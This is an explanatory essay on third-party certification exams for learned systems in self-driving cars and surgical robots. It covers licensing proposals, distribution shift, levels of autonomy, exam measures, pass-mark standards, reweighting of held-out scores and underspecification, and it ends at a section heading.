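# Certification Exams for Machine Learning Systems in Driving and Surgery

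## What is a certification exam for a learned system?

A certification exam for a learned system is a test, set by someone other than the developer, that the system must pass before anyone deploys it. A learned system gets its behaviour mainly from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. The software that drives a robotaxi is a familiar example, and researchers are building surgical robots that also learn from data. The idea of examining such systems comes from how societies license people. A new driver takes a road test before driving alone, and a surgeon completes years of supervised operating and a series of exams.

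Learned systems are much further along in driving than in surgery. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, carries passengers in more than a dozen US cities and reports over 200 million miles without a human driver, according to the National Law Review's *New Study Finds Waymo Vehicles Crash Far Less Than Human Drivers*. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026), a review, describes surgical robots as still working under a clinician's control and automating only narrow tasks. So far, learned systems have operated without human help only on animal tissue in laboratories.

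In a certification exam, an outside body sets the tasks and the pass mark, and a system must pass before it can be deployed. A benchmark, by contrast, is a shared set of tasks on which researchers compare systems, and nothing happens to a system that scores badly. A developer designs, runs and grades its own internal test to decide whether its product is ready. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, and an exam result can be part of that evidence.

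### Calls for a machine driving test

In October 2015, Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle, transport researchers at the University of Michigan, argued in *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars?* that self-driving vehicles should have to pass a licensing test as people do. They reasoned that sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, so performance on the road will vary as it does between people. They also described a provisional licence. A manufacturer confident about everything except night and snow could enter its vehicle for a test without either, receive a licence that excluded both, and return for the unrestricted test after improving the hardware or software. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (2016), an IDA study for the US Department of Defense, considered licences for a harder case, systems whose response to the same input can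 change over time, which makes comprehensive testing impractical or impossible.

In the United States, federal rules cover the car as a machine, including its airbags and seat belts, while the states license the driver. A self-driving car is both, so the World Economic Forum's *Self-driving cars could have to pass a driving test* (February 2018), written by a developer of autonomous shuttles, argued that it should pass both kinds of test. The article compared certification to a drug trial, in which regulators judge a medicine by whether patients recover and what side effects they suffer, even if nobody can fully explain how it works. An examiner could likewise put human drivers and the software through the same scenarios many times, and certify any car that did at least as well as the people. The exam's scenarios would have to resemble the traffic that the car will meet, just as a trial informs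 doctors about future patients only if its participants resemble them. The article does not discuss this condition.

*The case for certifying AVs before they take to the road* (Axios, 2019) modelled its proposal on the staged licensing of drivers, pilots and ship's officers, with simulations, road tests and outside review. Krisher reported in *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (2024) that Henry Liu, who runs the University of Michigan's test centre for automated vehicles and its mock town, Mcity, called for a national driver's test in October 2024. Liu wanted the test to check whether a vehicle can turn left at an intersection without a green arrow, halt at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. He said Europe and China already had basic third-party tests, while the United States let companies certify themselves. He argued that a company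 that felt ready for large-scale deployment should find such a test easy, but conceded that no test could prevent every crash.

These proposals differ in what a pass should establish. Liu wanted a minimum standard that would keep incompetent vehicles off the road, and a modest set of tasks can provide that. The World Economic Forum article proposed requiring proof that a car drives at least as well as people do, which takes far more evidence. In *Driver's licenses for autonomous systems*, Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues (2026) add the goal of public trust, which they think a familiar routine like the driving exam may build better than a technical checklist. They may well be right, but a test can reassure the public without measuring much.

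Officials have begun work on such exams. In June 2026, examiners from TÜV, Germany's technical inspection service, tried out an assessment method while riding in an automated research van on three runs of about five kilometres through Berlin, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Fahrerlos durch die Staustadt Berlin?*. A month later, Stillman reported in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, would seek comment on "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and on tests to measure them. A behavioural competency is a named skill, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in, that an examiner can test separately.

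### Training data, test data and conditions of use

Engineers train a vision system by showing it many labelled examples, such as photographs with a box around every road sign, and adjusting the software's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The training distribution is the mix of situations in those examples, including how often each occurs. An examiner can check ordinary software against a written specification of what each part should do. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that for a learned component, the training examples are the specification, and that they can never cover every possible input.

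Developers set aside some of their data as a held-out test set and score the finished system on it, which exposes a system that has only memorised its training examples. But if the held-out cases come from the same collection as the training cases, the score predicts performance only on that same mix of cases. Passengers and patients care about performance on the deployment distribution, meaning the situations that arise in use and how often they arise. Any difference between the collection's mix and the deployment distribution is called distribution shift.

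Shift can expose a weakness that held-out data hid. Suppose that snow partly covers one stop sign in a thousand in the training data, and that the system misreads half of those. On held-out data with the same mix, the fault adds 0.05 percentage points to the error rate, too little for anyone to notice. In a city where snow partly covers one sign in ten all winter, the same fault makes the system misread 5% of signs. These numbers are invented, but the National Academies describe how statistical learning tends to improve accuracy on common cases by allowing more errors on rare ones, which raises the error rate when the rare cases become common.

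Robots have carried out fully autonomous surgery on pig gallbladders outside the body. If a robot learned only from such specimens, its training distribution would be pig organs on a bench, while its deployment distribution would be living patients, who breathe, bleed and often have anatomy altered by disease. *Evolving surgical teams* reports that surgical models are usually trained on dozens of cases, too few for them to generalise well.

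A driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the range of places, speeds, weather and hours in which its maker declares it fit to drive. For example, an ODD might be daytime freeway driving in good weather. The deployment distribution also includes how often each permitted condition occurs, so two robotaxi fleets with the same ODD can meet very different traffic.

### Levels of autonomy

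SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the scale from 0 to 5 that engineers use to grade driving automation. Surgical researchers adapted the vehicle scale for surgery, according to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) uses Levels 1 to 5 of a surgical scale, and *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* briefly defines the upper levels.

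| Level | Driving | Surgery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The human does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or brief emergency braking | No autonomy |
| 1 | The system handles steering or speed; the human does the rest | The surgeon controls the robot continuously |
| 2 | The system handles steering and speed; the human watches the road | The robot performs preset actions for a specific task |
| 3 | The system does all the driving within its ODD; a human takes over on request | The robot makes a plan for the individual patient and executes it under supervision |
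| 4 | The system does all the driving within its ODD and handles its own failures | The robot performs whole procedures with minimal human intervention |
| 5 | The system drives wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could | The robot operates with no human involvement |

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged (Levels 3 to 5). Below Level 3, a licensed human supervises throughout, so the human's driving test still provides some assurance of safety. At Level 4, the occupant may be asleep and so unable to supervise.

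A system's automation level describes how driving tasks are meant to be divided between the human and the system. SAE International states that this division follows from the manufacturer's design, so an examiner cannot determine the level by watching the system drive. The developer therefore has to declare a level and an operational design domain (ODD), and the exam can check whether the system performs as declared. At Level 3 that includes asking the human to take over in good time, and at Level 4 it includes bringing the car to a safe stop without help.

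Few surgical robots reach the upper half of the scale. Lee and colleagues classified 49 that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between 2015 and 2023. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. The three at Level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. *Surgery 4.0*, a 2026 paper, instead puts bone milling at Level 4, because the robot cuts by itself once the surgeon has approved the plan. A robot's level of autonomy also doesn't show whether it uses machine learning. Makers reported machine-learning features to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, and those features helped with tasks such as moving the camera and measuring. A good record for a bone-milling robot that follows a programmed path is therefore weak evidence about a robot that learned to cut from examples.

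### Why a short test can be enough for a person

No profession relies on an exam alone. *Educational Measurement* (2026), a reference work from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), describes credentialing as verifying every credential a job requires, including a passed exam. Surgeons, for example, operate under the observation of senior colleagues for years before taking their final exams. Those who go on to operate with robots complete further simulation, practice on synthetic tissue, and credentialing for the particular machine.

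Even the driving test, which is short and given by a stranger, relies on more than the skills it measures. Sivak and Schoettle observed that most licensing tests check vision, knowledge of the rules, and the physical skills of driving. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, points out that the candidate must also show a birth certificate, which hardly anyone thinks of as part of the test. A 12-year-old who could pass every other part would still be refused a licence. In *Using a Driving Test as a Safety Metric*, Koopman (2020) argues that being a 16-year-old human stands in for the ability to cope with ambiguity, foresee consequences, and grow cautious when a situation turns strange.

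A driving examiner can infer from a few tasks how a candidate will handle many others because the examiner already knows so much about people. An examiner who sees a candidate yield to one pedestrian can reasonably conclude that the candidate will yield to a pedestrian in a different coat, at dusk, or on crutches, because the candidate has ordinary human eyesight, has lived among pedestrians for years, and does not want to be hurt or to hurt anyone.

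A rough calculation shows how much the reliability of a pass depends on that prior knowledge. A short test might pass every competent driver and, by luck, one incompetent candidate in five. If 80 of every 100 candidates are competent, 84 pass, and 80 of those (95%) are competent. If we give the same test to an unfamiliar kind of candidate, of whom only 20 in 100 are competent, 36 pass, and only 20 of those (56%) are competent.

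### Why the inference is weaker for a learned system

Nobody has comparable background knowledge about a new driving system. The World Economic Forum article called for tougher tests for machines because an examiner cannot count on them to have instincts, reflexes or a sense of self-preservation. *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* similarly argues that people get the benefit of the doubt, "rightly or wrongly", in ethical situations that the driving test does not cover, but that automated vehicles probably should not.

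The way these systems learn gives more specific grounds for doubt. They can give the right answer for the wrong reason. The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. Such a system could easily pass an exam in which all the bears stood in snow. Learned systems are also bad at detecting when something is unfamiliar. They learn only the features their training task required, so they may mistake a new object for a familiar one if it differs only in other features. A person baffled by something in the road usually slows down, but a system that doesn't detect anything unusual may not.

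Waymo's record suggests that the concern is practical. The National Law Review reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found the company's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. Yet Austin's school district documented 19 instances of Waymo cars passing its school buses, and federal regulators opened an investigation after reports that the cars had failed to stop for buses with flashing lights. At least 13 cars also drove into closed freeway construction zones. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles because they slowed for flooded roads but did not stop. Sivak and Schoettle had named flooded roads as a likely weak point in 2015. The incident counts do not include how many buses or floods the cars handled correctly, so they do not show that Waymo does worse than people in those situations. They do show that a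 system with a very good average can still fail at tasks an examiner would assume a human with the same crash record could do.

The main question is how far skill in one situation carries over to another. Learned systems do handle many cases that fall between their training examples, but the examiner does not know where this ability stops. Sivak and Schoettle thought that skill hardly carries over, because a vehicle either has the hardware and software for a situation or does not, and experience elsewhere does not help. That seems too strong for learned systems. In surgery the examiner has even less evidence, because no learned system has an independent operating record to inspect. *Evolving surgical teams* can only forecast that such systems will struggle with emergencies and unusual patients.

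Koopman concludes that a road test is necessary but not sufficient, and would use evidence of rigorous engineering the way licensing uses a teenager's age. Machines have some advantages as candidates. They do not drink or get tired, and one exam can cover every vehicle that runs the same software on the same hardware, although any fault the exam misses will also be in every one of those vehicles. Machines can also take a much longer exam than a person would tolerate. They will need to, because a machine's success on one task is evidence about fewer untested situations than a person's would be.

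## What should the exam measure, and how high should the pass mark be?

An exam's result depends on what the examiner counts as doing well, however long the exam is. An examiner could reasonably score at least seven things. The surgical entries in the table are hypothetical, since no learned system yet operates on people unsupervised.

| Measure | In driving | In surgery | What a good score can hide |
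|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm in a set hazard | A pedestrian steps out of a crowd into the car's path | Tissue shifts during a cut beside an artery | The system may get into such hazards more often than a person would |
| Rate of harm | Injury crashes per million miles | Bile-duct injuries per thousand gallbladder removals | Which people come to harm |
| Severity | Speed at impact | A scraped liver as against a severed bile duct | Frequent minor harm |
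| Keeping out of danger | Slowing down past a school at drop-off time | Exposing the anatomy fully before cutting | Slow reactions when a hazard arrives anyway |
| Obeying rules | Stopping for a school bus with flashing lights | Confirming the patient and the site before the first cut | Lawful behaviour that is unwise in the circumstances |
| Recognising its own limits | Refusing to enter a flooded road | Handing over when the anatomy looks unfamiliar | Stopping in a dangerous place or at a dangerous moment |
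| Avoiding excessive caution | Keeping clear of an ambulance's route | Finishing without needless pauses under anaesthetic | Recklessness |

### How one system can score well and badly

In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Police reported no injuries. According to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Waymo said the car braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, and that in the company's computer model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. An impact at 6 mph carries less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14 mph, so the car did well on severity.

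Koopman told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off, or taken another route, and would not have needed the panic stop. NHTSA (2026), the US road-safety regulator, listed other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. If Koopman is right, the car deserves a high mark for reacting but a low one for keeping out of danger.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction. A car that lingers in another driver's blind spot makes that driver more likely to cut in, even if the car then brakes well. Koopman notes that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records, so an exam made up only of sudden hazards could rank drivers in the wrong order. Such an exam would also miss ordinary failures. Liu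 and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand.

Whether a car follows traffic rules is easy to score but only loosely related to harm. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a recall of a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. A rolling stop at an empty junction rarely hurts anyone, but driving past a stopped school bus can kill a child. Even when a violation doesn't cause a crash, other people may have to compensate for the risk. Education Week (2026) reports that one school district has urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a scheduled stop.

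The last two measures in the table can conflict. A car that stops whenever it is unsure will score well on recognising its limits, but may still do harm. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports from San Francisco's fire department of robotaxis interfering with emergency work, and explain that a car can interfere in this way by stopping and staying put to avoid a crash. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that many Waymos froze and jammed major intersections during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Sometimes, though, a car should stay where it is. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet.

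An exam needs some cases in which stopping is correct and others in which it is a mistake. The UN's new regulation on automated driving forbids unreasonable disruption of traffic. A British proposal in the UN Economic Commission for Europe's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) would clarify that waiting at an unprotected turn does not count as unreasonable disruption, even though other drivers have to adapt. The timing of a stop matters even more in surgery, because a robot that halts halfway through a cut, with a vessel open, creates an emergency for the surgeon.

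The rate of harm, weighted by severity, comes closest to what passengers and patients care about. It is the hardest measure to observe before deployment, because serious harm is rare. The other measures are substitutes that an examiner can score in advance. Each needs its own minimum score, so that fast braking cannot make up for poor judgement.

### Compared with whom?

The average human is the lowest of the usual standards. Crash statistics provide an average for drivers, but the British government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) points out that this average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The average also depends on where people drive. Henry Liu told Zipper that Waymo's miles had mostly been on streets with limits of 35 mph or less, which makes a comparison with all human driving unfair. A surgical average has a similar problem because it combines surgeons who do an operation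 every day with those who do it twice a year.

The British government proposes to adopt a higher standard, that of a competent and careful human. The law commissions for Scotland and for England and Wales had earlier consulted on three options, which were a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and anything safer than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted machines to be safer than people in general, but they disagreed about which standard to set. When a previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against, some because they thought the standard was too low and others because they doubted that the vehicles could meet it.

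Nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers, so this standard has to be defined another way. The Dutch vehicle authority takes a careful driver to mean someone who drives well enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This definition is useful because an exam body could recruit such people and give them the same tests as the machine. The British government instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. It decided against a numerical target because early fleets will be too small to produce the data and collision figures arrive only after the decision to authorise. It expects good outcomes to follow from good behaviour, which is plausible but unproven.

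A different sort of standard, the best available alternative, compares the system with whatever the passenger or patient would otherwise have had. Koopman and Widen observe that mass transit is far safer than human driving, so robotaxis that merely matched human drivers could raise deaths by drawing people off buses and trains. For a patient, the alternative might be an expert surgeon, a course of drugs, or no operation at all. This comparison matters most to the individual, but a single national pass mark cannot reflect it because the answer differs from town to town.

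Engineering safety standards use another test, the absence of unreasonable risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, defines unreasonable risk as risk judged unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. Koopman and Widen argue that a system with a better overall record than human drivers can still fail this test, since it may behave negligently or shift risk onto other people. Similarly, a surgeon's excellent record does not make it acceptable to remove the wrong kidney. But the test is vague. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, whoever writes the safety case also decides what "acceptable" means. The test is therefore better suited to ruling out particular failures than to setting a pass mark.

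The UN regulation combines two of these standards. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that a system must match or exceed a competent human driver and that its manufacturer must show it poses no unreasonable risk. The regulation does not specify who that driver is. A proposed revision to the accompanying guidance, UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the competent and careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers would explain how they determined and applied it, allowing for national differences. They could compare their system with a modelled reference driver, check it against a list of behaviours, or combine approaches, and the guidance would not treat any of these as better. The guidance is still a draft, and governments may adopt it in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on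 Global Technical Regulation* (2026). This flexibility suits a safety case, in which a company makes its own argument, but in an exam it would let two companies pass by comparison with different drivers. The examiner would therefore have to choose one driver for both.

### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), is a computer model of someone who is sober and already looking at the hazard when it develops. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses it.

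Engineers simulate a hazard that another road user causes, such as a person jumping from the back of a double-parked truck. A model of an attentive driver calculates when the driver would respond, using a line fitted to data from people who had their eyes on the road. The faster the surprise unfolds, the shorter the response time. The model then simulates braking, swerving left and swerving right, and uses the best outcome. Waymo's software drives the same scenario, and the engineers compare the number of collisions and of "serious injury events". A collision between vehicles counts as a serious injury event if the predicted chance of serious injury is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for most pedestrians and cyclists, and 1.5% for child pedestrians.

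To pass, the software must do at least as well as NIEON on both counts within every group of similar conflicts. It must also do so across all conflicts with vehicles and, separately, across all conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists, where the reference driver reacts faster.

No real driver is as good as NIEON. Everyone sometimes looks away from the road, and people have to choose which way to swerve without knowing how each choice would turn out. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% when it replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

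Waymo's reference driver sets a demanding standard for reactions, but the test does not assess how the car got into the situation. It covers only conflicts that other people start, so a car would lose no marks for approaching a school too fast. The collision count leaves out impacts to the rear of the car, and the method does not estimate whether an emergency stop might cause a second crash with someone behind. Liu and colleagues say an examiner should assess that second crash too. Kusano and colleagues, who wrote as Waymo staff, say that the company covers other risks by other methods. Waymo also chooses how fast its reference driver reacts, and in a certification exam an outside body would have to set that.

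A surgical version would model how an alert surgeon responds to an event such as sudden bleeding. It would have the same gap unless the examiner also asked why the bleeding started.

### Harm that an average hides

Waymo's separate marks for pedestrians and cyclists address the problem that any overall score can improve while one group faces more danger. Suppose that human drivers in a city seriously injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians a year, and that an automated fleet doing the same driving injures 40 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total injuries fall by a quarter, from 100 to 75, but the danger to pedestrians rises by three quarters. The added risk falls on people who, unlike the occupants, did not choose to ride in the cars.

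The same thing can happen in an operating room. Take 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have unusual anatomy. Surgeons injure 1% of the ordinary patients and 4% of the unusual ones, 115 people in all. A robot injures 0.4% and 12%, which comes to 98. It wins on the average and triples the risk for the patients who were already hardest to treat. A robot that learned from mostly ordinary patients could easily end up with a record like this. (The numbers in both examples are invented.)

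RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned the government that aggregate comparisons with human drivers can mask important differences. Under the draft British principles, vehicles should avoid any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users. Differences between neighbourhoods also matter. Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 incidents in the San Francisco fire department's reports happened around the Tenderloin, a small, poor district.

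Setting a separate pass mark for each group requires enough test cases for every group, and each added group gives a good system another chance to fail by bad luck. If a good system has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent group tests, it will fail at least one of them about 40% of the time. The examiner should therefore pick a few groups in advance, based on who is most exposed, and test those thoroughly.

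### The case for a low pass mark

*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), published by the American research institute RAND, makes the best-known argument for admitting cars that are only slightly safer than people. It describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that projected US road deaths under 500 possible futures. In one, cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver go on sale in 2020, improve with experience until they are about 90% safer in 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until they are nearly perfect. Sales start in 2040, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though buyers adopt them faster. RAND found no conditions under which waiting for large safety gains led to fewer deaths in the long run.

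An earlier article, RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016), went further and suggested that even cars that drive slightly worse than people might save lives overall, if early use made them improve quickly. It also raised the concern that manufacturers might aim for the minimum if cars only had to be as good as human drivers.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier quotes a neurosurgeon who compared driverless cars to a drug that works so well that researchers end the trial early and stop giving anyone the placebo. That comparison supports testing at least as much as it supports deploying the cars quickly, because researchers decide to end a trial early based on data from the trial itself.

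RAND's result depends heavily on the length of the delay. An exam that held a car back for one year instead of twenty would lead to far fewer deaths. The policy also assumes that regulators can tell when a car is 10% safer than a human. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to do this, and an exam too crude to tell 10% safer from 10% more dangerous would sometimes pass cars that are more dangerous than human drivers. She also thought that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry, and concluded that the right threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband ran a self-driving company, Nuro, at the time. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work.

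Other critics question the benefits. Zipper argues that robotaxis will lead people to travel more by car. If deaths per mile fell by 10% and driving rose by 12%, slightly more people would die. RAND's model allows for changes in how much people drive, so the dispute is over the size of the effect. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, contend that lower speed limits, better infrastructure and existing vehicle technology could bring road deaths close to zero without any AI. Even if they are right, a country can do those things and also admit safe robotaxis. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher, told Medical Xpress (2017) that RAND's statistical case made good sense, but that the decision would also depend on how much people tolerate machine error compared with human error.

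I would not apply the argument to surgery without new evidence. It relies on large fleets that learn quickly from millions of miles, and surgical robots would have far fewer operations to learn from. Patients, unlike pedestrians, can at least consent to an early version.

### Choosing the pass mark

The standard settles which systems count as safe. The examiner still has to decide how sure to be, because any exam will pass some unsafe systems and fail some safe ones. Let *p* be the probability that a system is unsafe, given everything known about it, including its exam results. Let *L* be the cost of approving an unsafe system and *D* the cost of refusing a safe one, each measured against the correct decision. Approval then has an expected cost of *pL*, and refusal has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*D*. Approval is the better choice when

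*pL* < (1 − *p*)*D*, which rearranges to *p* < *D*/(*L* + *D*).

If approving an unsafe system does nine times as much harm as refusing a safe one (*L* = 9*D*), the examiner should approve a system only when the probability that it is unsafe is below 10%. If *L* = 99*D*, the limit is 1%.

*D* and *L* include more than deaths and injuries. *D* includes the crashes that a safe car would have prevented, the trips that a blind passenger could not make, and the operations that a patient went without. *L* includes the public backlash that Kalra feared. Lost livelihoods raise *L* and lower *D*, because taxi drivers lose work whether or not the approved system is safe. Suppose that, leaving jobs aside, *L* is 90 and *D* is 10, which gives a limit of 10%. If the harm to drivers from approval is equivalent to 2, *L* rises to 92, *D* falls to 8, and the limit drops to 8%.

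A 10% limit is strict when most candidates are incompetent. In the earlier example of a short test, only 20 candidates in 100 were competent, and 44% of those who passed were incompetent. To reduce that share to 10%, no more than one in 36 incompetent candidates could pass, rather than one in five.

The limit also depends on the circumstances. Where no surgeon can reach a bleeding patient, refusing a capable robot might do as much harm as approving an incapable one, and the limit would be 50%. The limit is much stricter when refusal means only a short delay. If a developer can fix the fault and return in six months, *D* covers only six months of lost benefits. If that makes *D* a tenth as large and *L* stays the same, the limit falls from 10% to about 1%. A licence for fifty cars in one district reduces both the harm and the benefit, but it also produces evidence, and the regulator can withdraw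 it before thousands of cars share the same fault.

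## How should the test cases relate to the training data?

An exam needs cases that resemble the system's future work and that played no part in building it. The developer's held-out test set is the easiest source, because its cases already exist and have labels. But those cases have the same mix as the training data, and the developer may have checked the system against them many times.

### What a held-out score estimates

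Call the training distribution *P* and the deployment distribution *Q*. Sort the cases into situations, such as "stop sign partly covered by snow", and let *p*(*s*) and *q*(*s*) be the share of cases that belong to situation *s* under each distribution. Let *r*(*s*) be the system's average loss in that situation. If a failure counts as 1 and a success as 0, *r*(*s*) is simply the failure rate. The expected loss under each distribution is then

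*R*(*P*) = Σ *p*(*s*) *r*(*s*)

*R*(*Q*) = Σ *q*(*s*) *r*(*s*)

where each sum runs over all situations. Held-out cases are random draws from the developer's collection, so their average loss settles on *R*(*P*) as their number grows. Collecting more of them narrows the margin of error around *R*(*P*) without moving the estimate any closer to *R*(*Q*).

If the two distributions differ only in their frequencies, the examiner can correct the estimate by giving each held-out case a weight of *q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*):

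*R*(*Q*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × [*q*(*s*)/*p*(*s*)] × *r*(*s*)

In the earlier stop sign example, snow partly covered one sign in 1,000 in the training data but covers one in ten in the new city, so each snowy sign gets a weight of 100 and each clear sign a weight of about 0.9. Among 10,000 held-out signs, about ten are snowy, and the system misreads five of those. Those errors come to 0.05% of all signs without the weights and 5% with them, which matches the rate in the new city.

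The corrected figure is uncertain because it rests on only ten signs. By chance, the system could have misread three or seven of them, which would have made the estimate 3% or 7%. The method also assumes that the examiner knows the new frequencies and that the failure rate within each situation is the same in both places. If "snow" meant a light dusting in the training data but means a thick crust in the new city, the weighted estimate will be wrong.

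Reweighting fails altogether for situations missing from the data. Their *p*(*s*) is zero, so calculating the weight would mean dividing by zero, and there are no held-out cases to weight. Suppose 2% of the signs in the new city have a design that never appeared in the data, and the system misreads 0.1% of the familiar signs. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 2.1%, and only tests on the new design can narrow that range.

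In practice, changes in frequency and gaps in the data often occur together. The National Academies give the example of a medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital and then used at one that treats military veterans or rural people. Weights can correct for a higher share of older patients, but not for a disease absent from the university hospital's data. They also cannot correct for differences between simulated training data and the real world.

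### Equal scores, different systems

Reweighting doesn't address another weakness of held-out scores. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different systems that score equally well on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set the system's starting point, determine which of these systems the developer gets, rather than the training data.

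They trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the same photographs, changing only those random numbers. On ordinary held-out photographs, the 50 versions averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A version's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. A larger classifier trained on far more images was more accurate on every kind of damaged photograph, but its 30 versions still varied, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points on low-contrast images compared with 0.1 on ordinary ones.

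The same thing happened with a medical system designed for real use. D'Amour and colleagues made ten versions of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again differing only in their random starting point. They tested all ten on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Accuracy varied more between versions on the new camera than on the standard test set. Two versions' confidence scores were equally reliable on four familiar cameras but differed markedly in reliability on the new one. The new-camera set had only 287 images, but the researchers calculated that this was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

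Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of misleading training data. In a skin-cancer example that the same paper cites, doctors had drawn ink marks around suspicious lesions, and a classifier came to rely on the ink. Retraining on those pictures would probably produce the same fault, because the ink does predict cancer in them. An underspecified process, by contrast, may produce a sound system in one training run and a flawed one in another, even with identical data.

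For an examiner, this means that a pass applies to one trained version, not to the method that produced it. It also means that some test cases must deliberately differ from the training data, because differences between versions may not show up on other cases. One useful test is to change a single irrelevant feature, such as the background, and check whether the system's answer changes.

### Surgical models at new hospitals

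Surgical researchers have begun to measure how much a system's performance drops outside its training data. The systems in these studies analyze video of operations and do not perform surgery.

Rau, Endo and colleagues (2025) report in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models for Surgical Artificial Intelligence* that many published tests use new patients from the same hospital as the training data, with the same equipment and the same people labelling the images. They also compared specialised models with general ones such as GPT-4o, which had no specific training for the tasks. A specialised tool-recognition model did far better than GPT-4o on test cases from the dataset it had learned from, but one tested on a different dataset did worse than GPT-4o. An exam that used only familiar data could therefore rank two candidates in the wrong order.

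*Development of an AI-driven digital assistance system for real-time safety evaluation* reports a more reassuring result for a model that identifies the phase of a keyhole liver operation. Without retraining, the model averaged 89.5% accuracy on 122 videos from a centre that had supplied no training data, compared with 91% in the internal test. The drop is small, but the videos came from a single centre, and telling five broad phases apart is easier than finding a bile duct. In *CPKD* (2025), a model that recognises the phases of an endoscopic operation reached about 88% on 95 videos from two outside centres, slightly below its internal score. The standard deviation was about 12 points, so the model may have done poorly on some videos. The researchers attributed the drop to differences in tools and in the doctors' experience.

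Systems have done worse on finer tasks. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Cosma, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems for gallbladder removal, including one that marks where it is safe to cut. The usual score for this task, F1, is high only if the system finds most of the safe area and marks little else. The system's F1 for safe areas fell from 0.70 in internal testing to 0.58 in outside validation, where it found only 52% of the safe area. Its overall accuracy in outside validation was still 92%, because most of each picture is easily recognised background. Another program picks out the video clip of an operation that shows whether the surgeon exposed the anatomy properly. Its clips were usable in 91% of 100 held-out videos, but in only 75% of 144 cases from four centres.

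Scores can drop even more when a system moves from practice equipment to living patients. *Real‐Time Tool Detection in Laparoscopic Datasets for Surgical Training in Low‐Resource Settings* reports that tool detectors were nearly perfect on video from surgical training exercises. On video from inside patients, a stricter score that also rewards placing the box around a tool precisely fell by about 20% to 50%. Smoke, glare and instruments that block the view are rare in the training exercises. These studies cover different tasks and use different measures, so their figures cannot be ranked. But the drops range from almost nothing to half, so an examiner cannot safely guess a system's score on outside data from its score on held-out data.

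### Four ways to draw the cases

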